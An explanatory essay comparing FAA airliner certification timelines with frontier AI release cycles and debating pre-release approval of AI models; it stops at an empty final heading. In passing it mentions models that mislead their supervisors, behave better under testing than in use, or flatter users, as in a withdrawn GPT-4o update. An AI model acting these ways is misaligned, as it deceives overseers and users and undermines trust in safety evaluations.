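# Aircraft Certification Timelines and Frontier AI Release Cycles

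## How an airliner is approved and how a frontier model is released

Aircraft certification is the process by which a government checks that an aircraft is safe before the public flies in it. A new type of airliner generally cannot enter service until the regulator has approved its design. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and the company that builds it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, tests it and decides when to release it. Certifying a new airliner usually takes five to ten years, while the leading AI developers replace their best models every few months. Some lawmakers now want frontier models to pass a government review before release, as airliners do.

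### How a new airliner gets its type certificate

The main approval an airliner needs is a type certificate, which the regulator issues for the aircraft's design. It covers the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define the aircraft, and it limits how airlines may operate it. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* treats engines and propellers as separate products, so an airliner's engines need a type certificate too.

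The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a short public guide, divides the whole process into seven phases, two of which concern the factory. FAA staff work from a much longer manual, *Type Certification* (2023), which covers the design approval in detail.

**Application.** The manufacturer first briefs FAA engineers on the proposed design, especially any unusual features. It then files a formal application with drawings, basic data and a first version of its certification plan. The FAA appoints a project manager and a team of engineers, test pilots and manufacturing inspectors. For a project of this size, a board of FAA managers oversees them. Under an earlier edition of the manual, the FAA's *Type Certification* (2007), staff should reject an application if the plan suggests that the company does not understand the scale of the project.

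**The certification basis.** Next, the FAA draws up the certification basis, the list of rules and special conditions that the manufacturer must show one particular design to meet, and the manufacturer agrees to it. *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison of the US and European processes by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example of how specific the rules are. An aircraft must still be able to fly on and land safely after its tail hits an eight-pound bird at a stated speed.

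For a new design, the date of application determines which version of the rules applies. If the design has a novel feature that those rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes a special condition, a rule for that project, and normally publishes it for public comment. For example, when makers of small aircraft began to use composite materials for load-bearing structures in the 1980s, the FAA handled those designs through special conditions until it added standards for composites to the general rules in 1993. Once the FAA and the manufacturer have agreed on which rules and special conditions apply, the FAA does not impose new policy on the project unless it needs to address an unsafe feature that it has already made other manufacturers correct. The manufacturer therefore knows what it has to prove years before the first delivery.

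**The plan for showing compliance.** For each rule on the list, the manufacturer proposes how it will prove that the design complies, whether by ground test, flight test, engineering analysis or similarity to something the FAA has already accepted. It also lists the parts and prototypes it will test and the documents it will submit. FAA staff judge whether the plan, if carried out, would establish compliance. They also decide which findings to make themselves, though according to GAO the agency typically delegates 90 per cent or more of findings to approved staff inside the manufacturer.

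**Ground and flight tests.** The manufacturer then builds test articles and tests them. Before an official test, the FAA approves a step-by-step test plan with pass/fail criteria, and inspectors check that the article matches the drawings. This check, called a conformity inspection, matters because a result from a part that differs from the design proves little about the design. On the ground, engineers test for problems such as metal fatigue and flammability, and they drop the landing gear to see whether it holds.

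The manufacturer's pilots test the aircraft first, and with few exceptions the company needs an experimental airworthiness certificate from the FAA for these flights. The company reports the results, and the FAA reviews them. If the aircraft looks likely to meet the rules, the FAA issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which allows official flight testing to begin. FAA pilots, or people the agency has authorised, then repeat selected tests to check the company's figures. Further flights test whether the aircraft and its equipment work reliably.

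Throughout type certification, the FAA distinguishes between showing compliance and finding it. The manufacturer *shows* compliance by submitting evidence and arguing from it, and the FAA *finds* compliance by accepting the argument. The manufacturer must resolve every failure to comply and sign a statement that the design meets the certification basis. The FAA must also find that the design has no unsafe feature, whether or not a specific rule covers it. The board then reviews the outstanding items at a final meeting, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

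Besides the type certificate, an airliner needs two more approvals before it can carry passengers. The first is a production certificate, which the FAA grants after auditing the manufacturer's quality system and deciding that the company can consistently build aircraft that match the approved design. The manufacturer can apply for both certificates at the same time but cannot receive the production certificate first. The second is an airworthiness certificate, which each finished aircraft needs. The regulator therefore examines the design in depth once, then mostly checks whether each aircraft matches it and is fit to fly. If the manufacturer later makes a major change to the design, it must get the change approved, usually through an amended type certificate.

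The European procedure is similar enough to the American one that each regulator can accept much of the other's work. Unlike the FAA, EASA approves the manufacturer's design organisation as well as the aircraft. EASA officials told GAO that the design organisation makes all the compliance findings itself, under EASA's oversight.

### How a developer releases a frontier model

AI developers have no common manual for releasing a model. The order of the steps varies by company, but most releases go through the same stages.

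The first is a very large training run, which produces the base model. The developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, code and other material and trains a neural network on thousands of specialised chips to predict what comes next in it. The base model has a great deal of knowledge and skill but is awkward to use, because it may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind instead of an answer. Nobody specifies its abilities beforehand the way engineers specify the load a wing must bear. The developer can forecast roughly how capable the model will be, and tests it to find out the rest.

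Post-training is the later training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model also learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Post-training can make a model much more capable, and a developer can repeat it on the same base model and release the result as a new version.

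By this point employees are often using the model, for instance to write the company's software or to help with research on the next model. A developer's own use of a model it has not released is called internal deployment. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it flies, but an AI developer needs no equivalent permission to use an unreleased model internally.

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. Testers might check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it misleads the people supervising it, and how easily users can get around its refusals. The developer's own staff do most of this testing. Some developers also give early access to outside testers, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department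 body that tests frontier models. The developer compares the results with thresholds in its published safety policy and decides which safeguards to add.

Those thresholds are the nearest thing in AI to a certification basis, but they resemble one only loosely. The company that wants to sell the model also writes the standard and judges whether the model has met it. Post-training also often continues during the evaluations, so testers may be examining an earlier version than the one customers will get, a problem that conformity inspections exist to prevent for aircraft.

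Many releases begin with a limited preview, in which the developer gives selected customers or researchers access to the model and watches how they use it. For general release, the developer either offers the model as a service running on its own computers or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. It usually also publishes a model card or system card describing the model and how it was tested. After release, the developer may still retrain the model, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards, sometimes under the same name, until it replaces the model with a successor.

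As of December 2026, the law required few of these steps, and no statute in the three places below required a regulator to approve a model before release.

- **United States.** No federal statute required a developer to test a frontier model or submit it for review. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may share models with the government before release, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as voluntary.
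- **California.** A state law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and requires a transparency report before or at the same time as the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.
- **European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They do not have to wait for the Commission's consent before release.

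Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed AI licensing law would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

### Approval, disclosure, audit and recall

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell or release a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. The type certificate is an example. The company bears the burden of proof and must keep the product off the market while the regulator decides.

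Disclosure requires much less. A developer in California must publish a transparency report, but it can do so on the day of release, and nobody has to agree with its contents. The hope is that customers, journalists and prosecutors will use the information.

An audit gives an outside check on what a company reports about itself. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would make large frontier developers hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the auditor would judge whether the company was managing catastrophic risks adequately. Because the audits would follow a fixed schedule rather than model releases, a developer could release two models between audits, although the draft would also let the government order extra audits after a substantial change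 to a model.

Regulators can ground an aircraft after certifying it, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. An AI developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users.

Aviation uses approval, audit and recall together, so an AI law could combine them too, and the bills in Congress have been shifting between them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, relied on model cards, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, a revised version was one of three federal bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power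 to block dangerous models. That power is weaker than an approval requirement, because a developer can release a model unless the regulator intervenes. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Requiring approval before a frontier model's release would apply to AI a method developed for a very different product. Manufacturers build an airliner design for decades and airlines fly the aircraft for decades more, which justifies a long initial examination. A frontier model may have a successor within months, and it is unclear whether a regulator could learn enough about the model in that time to justify delaying its release.

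## How long each process takes and where the time goes

### What the official figures count

According to the FAA, certifying a new aircraft type can take five to nine years, which is close to the common estimate of five to ten years for a new airliner. An amended type certificate typically takes three to five years. The agency counts from the manufacturer's application. It gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing applied in January 2012 and received approval in March 2017.

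When a manufacturer applies for certification, it has drawings and a plan but usually no aircraft, so the five to nine years include a lot of design work, prototype building and all of the testing. A careful manufacturer would do most of that even without a regulator.

Two five-year periods in the rules are easy to confuse with these estimates. EASA sets five years for a large-aircraft certification project and can extend the period. In the United States, an application for a transport aircraft is valid for five years under *14 C.F.R. Subpart B*, unless the manufacturer shows at the outset that it needs longer and the FAA agrees. Both limits apply to the manufacturer, not the regulator. The application date fixes which version of the safety rules applies, so the limits stop a manufacturer from certifying a design against rules that are badly out of date. A manufacturer that runs out of time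 has to apply again or accept a later version of the rules.

### Eight airliners from the DC-9 to the 777X

The table covers five new types and three derivatives, which are aircraft the regulator approves as changed versions of an earlier design. "Launch" is the month the manufacturer committed to the programme, which is only a rough substitute for the application date. Boeing applied to certify the 787 in March 2003, thirteen months before launching it, and the 737 MAX five months after launch.

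| Aircraft | Launch | First flight | FAA certification | Launch to certification | First flight to certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-9 | Apr 1963 | 25 Feb 1965 | 23 Nov 1965 | 2.6 years | 271 days |
| 737-100 | Feb 1965 | 9 Apr 1967 | 15 Dec 1967 | 2.8 years | 250 days |
| 747-100 | Apr 1966 | 9 Feb 1969 | 30 Dec 1969 | 3.7 years | 324 days |
| 777-200 | Oct 1990 | 12 Jun 1994 | 19 Apr 1995 | 4.5 years | 311 days |
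| 787-8 | Apr 2004 | 15 Dec 2009 | 26 Aug 2011 | 7.3 years | 619 days |
| 737 MAX 8 (derivative) | Aug 2011 | 29 Jan 2016 | 8 Mar 2017 | 5.5 years | 404 days |
| 737 MAX 10 (derivative) | Jun 2017 | 18 Jun 2021 | 20 Oct 2026 | 9.3 years | 1,950 days |
| 777-9, the first 777X (derivative) | Nov 2013 | 25 Jan 2020 | None by November 2026 | 13 years so far | More than 2,400 days so far |

The figures depend on the end point chosen. Lobner's *How Long Does it Take to Certify a Commercial Airliner?* compares airliners by the time from first flight to first delivery. For the DC-9 this was 205 days, ending when Delta received the first one on 18 September 1965. The FAA did not certify the design until 66 days later, 271 days after the first flight.

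From launch to certificate, each new type in the table took longer than the one before it. The time from first flight to certificate was slightly shorter for the 777 in the 1990s than for the 747 a quarter of a century earlier, but it then doubled for the 787. Airbus also took a long time in those years, with 594 days from first flight to European certificate for the A380 and 473 for the A350. The dates don't show how much of the growth came from stricter rules and how much from more complicated aircraft, but Boeing's own troubles clearly don't explain all of it.

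Derivatives have a mixed record of saving time. FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005), the official record of the 737's approvals, lists eleven series on one type certificate, beginning with the 737-100 in 1967. The 737-300 was approved in November 1984, 264 days after its first flight. The 737-400 took 196 days and the 737-500 took 227. The original 737 took 250 days, so a derivative in that period saved little flight testing. It mostly saved earlier work, because Boeing already had a fuselage, a factory and a body of accepted evidence.

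The 737 MAX 8 took less time than the all-new 787 but, measured from launch, a year longer than the all-new 777. The two later MAX versions took longer than any new type in the table. Boeing had hoped to have the smallest, the 737 MAX 7, certified in 2022, but the FAA certified it in August 2026. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) says the process took more than eight years. That count appears to start with the MAX 7's flight-test and analysis programme, which Airways dates to 2018, seven years after Boeing launched the aircraft.

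### Where the years go

Design and building take most of the time in a normal programme. For the first six aircraft in the table, 70 to just over 80 per cent of the time from launch to certificate passed before the first flight. During those years the FAA agrees the certification basis and reviews test plans, but the manufacturer sets the pace. Boeing planned to first fly the 787 in 2007, but shortages of fasteners, unfinished sections from suppliers and a weakness where the wings join the body delayed the flight by more than two years.

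Siemens, which sells engineering software to manufacturers, puts the 787's flight testing at 4,645 hours, shared among several aircraft. Their combined flying averaged about seven and a half hours a day between first flight and certification.

Boeing (2026) counts nearly 1,000 test flights in the MAX 10's certification programme. Over the 1,950-day test period, that is about one flight every two days, even though the programme had more than one aircraft. Flying alone cannot explain why the MAX 10 needed almost five times as long as the MAX 8.

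Much of the remaining time went to fixing faults and proving that the fixes worked. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that both the MAX 7 and the MAX 10 had problems with the system that keeps ice off the engines. The system could overheat and damage the engine's inlet. Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 with a temporary exemption while it worked on a repair, but withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. The MAX 7 then couldn't be certified until the redesign was finished. By then, the FAA was also examining Boeing's work more closely after the two MAX crashes.

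The 777X has had a longer series of faults. Flying lists design and parts-quality problems, and a test flight in late 2020 in which the aircraft's nose pitched without the pilots commanding it. In May 2021 the FAA told Boeing that the aircraft was not ready for official flight testing, and it did not authorise those flights until July 2024. Boeing then paused test flights for several months after finding broken parts in the structure that attaches the engines.

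The engines caused more trouble in 2026. In September, KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reported that a seal was wearing out too soon, but that GE expected to deal with it without delaying the aircraft's entry into service in 2027. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* said certification was heading for another delay. Emirates, the largest customer, does not expect its first aircraft until the end of 2027, according to *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*.

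It is hard to tell from the dates how much of the 777X's delay to attribute to the FAA. The agency held back official testing for three years after its 2021 letter because it judged the design and the evidence immature. If it was right, that time went to fixing the aircraft, but if it was too cautious, some of the time was spent waiting.

Some applications wait before any work on them begins. The most detailed account of this is an older audit, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2010), which drew on a panel of 19 experts and interviews with 13 companies and industry groups. When the FAA lacked the staff to begin a project, it put the application on a waiting list and sent the company a letter announcing a 90-day delay, then another letter if the project was still waiting after 90 days. The same engineers and inspectors also oversaw aircraft already in service, and that work had priority. In June 2010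 the branch that certifies aircraft had a backlog of 47 projects.

Ten of the 13 companies also complained to GAO that the FAA had treated similar submissions differently. Part of the cause was rules that specify a result, such as a maximum braking distance, and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. Such rules can accommodate new technology, but they require more judgement from each FAA office, and offices sometimes disagree. One company reported a delay of more than five years and millions of dollars in costs.

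Cases like that were unusual. The panel thought serious problems arose less than 10 per cent of the time, and 17 of its 19 members described industry's experience with aircraft certification as positive. GAO's review covered everything from replacement parts to whole aircraft, so its findings do not show how long an airliner typically waits. GAO also criticised the FAA for not measuring whether its own reforms were working.

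The two MAX programmes give a rough idea of how long the last stage of certification takes. In June 2026 the FAA's deputy administrator said the agency was in the final stages of certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). The MAX 7 received its certificate about two months after that statement and the MAX 10 about four months after it. This stage still involves work, including reviewing the last documents and settling open items.

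The FAA does less work on a certification than the length of the process suggests. Siemens estimates that FAA experts spent more than 200,000 hours on the 787, which is about 100 years of full-time work, or a dozen people working full time for the eight years between application and certificate. In 2010 the FAA's aircraft certification branch had 640 engineers. A larger staff could shorten waiting lists, but it could not have fixed Boeing's fastener shortage or redesigned the MAX's engine inlets.

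### The FAA's plan to shorten certification

The FAA's current reform aims to cut paperwork by reducing the number of special conditions, exemptions and equivalent-level-of-safety findings that a new airliner needs. An exemption excuses a manufacturer from a rule, while an equivalent-level-of-safety finding lets it achieve the rule's purpose by another method. In 2025 the FAA promised to propose new certification standards by December of that year, but it published the proposal about six months late, on 26 June 2026.

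All three require the agency to consider one project at a time, even when it has given other manufacturers the same answer for years. The proposal would write the most common answers into the general rules. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, it covers subjects such as emergency exits, lavatory fire protection and thrust reverser controls, and would bring many American rules closer to the European ones. A manufacturer selling in both markets would then have fewer differences to resolve.

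The comment period closed on 24 September, after an extension. Ryan writes that as of 1 October the FAA had not announced a date for a final rule. On 30 September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had called for faster certification and warned that the United States could fall behind China.

The proposal may well save manufacturers money and months of correspondence, but it would probably have done little for the aircraft that prompted the complaints. Boeing's difficulties with the MAX 10 and 777X were mainly about whether particular systems were safe, and manufacturers would still have to find and fix faults under simpler rules.

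### How often AI developers replace their best models

The release interval, the time between one release and the next, is much easier to observe than the length of a certification project, but it depends on what counts as a release. The next table includes only flagships, the most capable general-purpose model that each company offered to the public at the time. Public previews count as releases, and the dates are those of the companies' announcements. The table covers the seven months from 5 August 2025 to 5 March 2026, and all three companies have released newer models since.

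| Release | Developer | Model | Days since the developer's previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 113 |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 |
| 12 Nov 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 97 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 238 |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 29 |
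| 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 84 |

Anthropic's average interval between flagship releases was 65 days and OpenAI's was 81. Google's was 166, though that is the average of only two intervals. Together, the three companies released a flagship every 24 days on average. The releases were unevenly spaced, with three from 12 to 24 November and none in the eight weeks after GPT-5.2.

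Other reasonable ways of counting give very different totals. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were cheaper models that many customers used in place of the flagships. OpenAI also released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, built mainly for programming. Adding those five raises the count from ten to fifteen and cuts the average interval to 15 days. Counting only models with a new whole number in their names leaves two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Including xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers would raise any of these totals.

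Counting only new base models would be the strictest approach and the most useful for comparison with aircraft, since a new base model is the closest equivalent to a new aircraft type. But developers often do not disclose whether a release has a new base model or only new post-training, so outsiders cannot make this count reliably.

A model's time in the lead is separate from how soon its maker replaces it. One widely used test, SWE-bench Verified, measures how many of 500 real software problems a model can solve. Claude Opus 4.1 led on the developers' published scores for two days, until GPT-5 beat it by less than half a percentage point. GPT-5 led for 53 days, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 51 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for five. Claude Opus 4.5 then solved 80.9 per cent of the problems. None of the later flagships in the table had beaten that score by 5 March, 101 days later.

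Leads of half a point mean little, because the developers ran the test in somewhat different ways. The leader also varied by test. On its release, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, but not on SWE-bench. In this period, a model's lead on a given test generally lasted from a few days to a few months.

### Duration and frequency

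The five to nine years for aircraft certification is how long one product takes, while the 24 days between AI releases is how often products appear. The gap between these figures therefore doesn't rule out approval before release for AI. A slow process can still deliver a product every month if enough products are going through it at once.

The relation is simple when the process is running steadily:

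*Products under way = products finished per year × years each one takes*

If certification took six years and the regulator approved one aircraft a month, 72 projects would be under way at any time. Airlines would see a new aircraft every month, and each would have started certification six years earlier.

The FAA can approve aircraft in quick succession even when each takes years to develop. It approved the 737-200 six days after the 737-100, although each had taken years to develop. It certified the MAX 7 and the MAX 10 within three months of each other in 2026, after one had spent eight years in testing and the other nine years in development. Across all products, GAO counted 4,248 design approvals in the 2009 fiscal year, or more than eleven a day. Most were for parts and modifications much simpler than an airliner, but even for these, the daily rate does not measure how long each review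 took.

The same arithmetic applies to frontier models. If a regulator took 90 days to review each flagship and a new one came out every 24 days, it would have about four reviews in progress at once. If each review took six months, it would have seven or eight. Either workload would require many skilled staff but would not be unreasonable. Customers would still get a flagship every 24 days on average, but each model would arrive 90 days or six months later than it does now.

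This depends on two conditions. First, the regulator must have enough staff to run reviews in parallel. A team that could handle only one 90-day review at a time would approve four models a year, and its queue would keep growing. Second, developers must be able to keep working on the next model while the last one is under review, which the law allowed as of December 2026. They would lose whatever they normally learn from public use before building a successor, which might slow them somewhat.

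Review time matters even when it doesn't change how often models are released. GPT-5 held its SWE-bench lead for 53 days. If OpenAI alone had faced a 90-day review, a better model would have been on the market before GPT-5 appeared, whereas the same delay for all three companies would have left the order of their releases unchanged. Assessing a review's effect therefore requires knowing both the interval between releases and how long developers already hold a finished model before releasing it.

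### From a finished model to its release

The closest aviation equivalent of that period is the time from first flight to certification. By first flight the aircraft exists, and most of the remaining work is finding out how it behaves and fixing what is wrong. The six airliners in the table that the FAA certified before 2020 took about eight to twenty months to get from first flight to certification, far less than five to nine years. Developers publish the corresponding dates for AI models only occasionally, and the known cases vary widely.

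**GPT-4.** OpenAI finished training the base model in August 2022 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. The company said it spent more than six of those months making the model safer and better at following instructions. By comparison, the 737-100 took about eight months to go from first flight to certification.

**Llama 2.** Meta reported training these models from January to July 2023 and released the weights on 18 July, at most eighteen days after training ended. The base models may have been finished earlier, because Meta's dates do not separate their training from the later training.

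OpenAI announced results for its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. The company had changed the model in between, so customers did not receive exactly the system that produced the December results.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but at first withheld the largest version because of concern about misuse. No regulator had asked for the delay. OpenAI released smaller versions in stages and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

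Some of these periods include more than testing. Post-training took up part of the time for GPT-4 and o3, and a developer may also hold a finished model until it has enough computing power to serve customers or the commercial timing is good. Boeing also keeps altering an aircraft's design during flight tests. Changes to a model can be much larger, though, because a base model may still gain much of its eventual skill after its first training run, whereas an airliner already has its wings and engines when it first flies.

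Short release intervals are also a poor guide to how long each model has existed. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The company said it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. It released a different model, GPT-5, less than three weeks later.

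## The case that approval before release cannot keep pace

A regulator could keep up with a new flagship model every 24 days by running several reviews at once, but only if its reviewers knew what to test for. Critics of pre-market approval argue that reviewers often wouldn't know, because the standards would be out of date by the time they were finished.

### The argument from slow standards

Safety standards tend to take years to develop. The FAA added composite standards to its general rules only years after manufacturers had begun using the materials. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce technical standards by April 2025 to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The bodies missed the deadline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took only about ten months, but it lets developers choose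 many of the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable.

Even in ten months, the three leading developers would release about a dozen flagship models at the pace of late 2025 and early 2026. New models can also become powerful in ways that the people drafting a rule did not foresee. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of reasoning models, which owe much of their skill to heavy post-training. Governments had been using thresholds for the amount of computing used in training to decide which models to regulate. According to Ball, many of those thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, although the models were plainly at the frontier.

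If both points are right, a regulator that follows its written standards will approve some dangerous models because it is testing for the last generation's dangers, and will hold back some safe ones because they break a rule that no longer makes sense. For example, a rule that every model must refuse detailed questions about certain pathogens would block a model whose developer had found a reliable way to give such answers only to verified laboratories.

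The argument's weak point is its assumption that a regulator must write detailed tests in advance. Aviation rules that specify only a result, such as a braking distance, go out of date slowly, and special conditions can cover what they miss. An AI regulator could try the same approach, but it would first need results it could measure. There is no unit comparable to metres of braking distance for how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

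### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The general argument is much older than frontier AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can easily control a young technology but knows too little about its harms to say what needs controlling. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology is so widespread that control is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

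Critics of approval can use the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to predict early on, since a regulator reviewing a new kind of model may well worry about the wrong ones. Collingridge's advice supports them less. He recommended decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly, and holding a model back for three months is much easier to reverse than publishing its weights. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) suggests that AI regulation itself may be easier to reverse than regulation in other fields, which would be a reason to try some of it and learn from the results.

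Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, put more of the blame on legal institutions. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with two colleagues, he attributed the "pacing problem" to two causes. Laws often assume that a technology will stay much the same, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws have been getting slower.

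One example is the FRONTIER Act, which lawmakers introduced in July 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by late August, when the bill was a month old, Representative Suhas Subramanyam already wanted to add language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

Some supporters of strict regulation make the same complaint. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill of December 2026, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block releases. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest current proposal but say its biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At its average interval of 81 days, OpenAI would replace its flagship model six times before then. But the emergency power to halt a model would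 start almost immediately, so the delay applies mainly to the standards and routine testing.

### Why drug approval fits frontier AI poorly

The most careful academic critique, Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), compares frontier models with medicines and bases its account of regulation on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may be sold. It defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Carpenter and Ezell argue that much of the value of approval regulation comes from combining these two powers, because firms then test more thoroughly than they otherwise would, and behave well because they will need the same regulator's approval for their next product.

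The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, and customers can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or connect it to software that lets it take actions. Any of these changes may alter the risks, so the regulator has to decide which ones create a new product that needs its own approval. Constant change also makes it harder to learn from experience after release. Drug regulators can combine reports from thousands of patients because all of them took the same molecule, whereas reports about a model may concern several versions.

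Speed causes only some of this trouble. If developers changed their models as rarely as Boeing changes an airliner, a regulator could treat each version as a separate product and gather years of experience with it. But customers could still modify the model, and the regulator would be no better at telling which modifications matter.

The second difficulty Carpenter and Ezell raise is uncertainty about the harms. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and what it leads to, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common it is. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in that way, and some of the possible harms may not have occurred to anyone yet. Carpenter and Ezell point out that testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Financial regulators were running stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but the tests did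 not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

More time would help somewhat, since drug regulators built up their knowledge over decades and testers of frontier models often have only months before the next one comes out. But a slower release schedule would not by itself produce statistics on an event that has never happened, or stop a model from behaving differently when it is being tested.

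The third difficulty, unrelated to speed, is that many companies share the work. A bank might build a service on another company's model, add its own safeguards and decide who can use it. The bank's decisions affect the risk, but it may lack the developer's expertise and confidential information about the model. The FDA can rely on doctors, insurers and the courts to influence how people use a drug after approval, but comparable institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

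Enforcement would also be hard even if approval were fast. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face nothing like that scrutiny. A developer might train a model without telling the regulator, or a laboratory might move to a country with weaker rules. Thieves could steal a model's weights before its release, so the regulator might need to control training as well as release. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and the owners of large data centres may notice it.

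Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the two most serious obstacles. Both would remain even if developers released only one model a decade. Their paper is therefore better evidence that approval would be difficult than that it would be too slow.

They also say that they have not shown approval to be impossible. The FDA's own powers grew in stages. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market once they were on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. AI regulation could develop similarly, with regulators gradually learning what to test from reporting rules and incident records. The drawback, which the authors acknowledge, is that the worst harms might happen first and be hard to recover from.

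### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued both for and against requiring approval before release. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and independent experts to audit the results. Together these proposals came close to pre-market approval. Carpenter notes that libertarian organisations and writers quickly opposed the idea.

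Two years later, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like the EU's. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". (The EU's AI Act requires no such approval for general-purpose models.) He also told another senator that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far.

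Altman's change of position is weak evidence for the pacing argument. The 2025 hearing was about keeping America's lead in AI, so he was mainly objecting to delay, not to standards that go out of date. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in his position both times. In 2023, a licensing requirement might have kept smaller rivals out, although Altman said he did not want to burden them. By 2025, the company faced stronger competition, including from China.

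Altman has since changed his position again. Hashim and colleagues report that in late November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for standards to keep people in control of AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Like Altman's 2023 proposal, this would have developers meet a safety condition before going further, but it relies on agreement among them instead of a government licence.

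### Overseeing the developer

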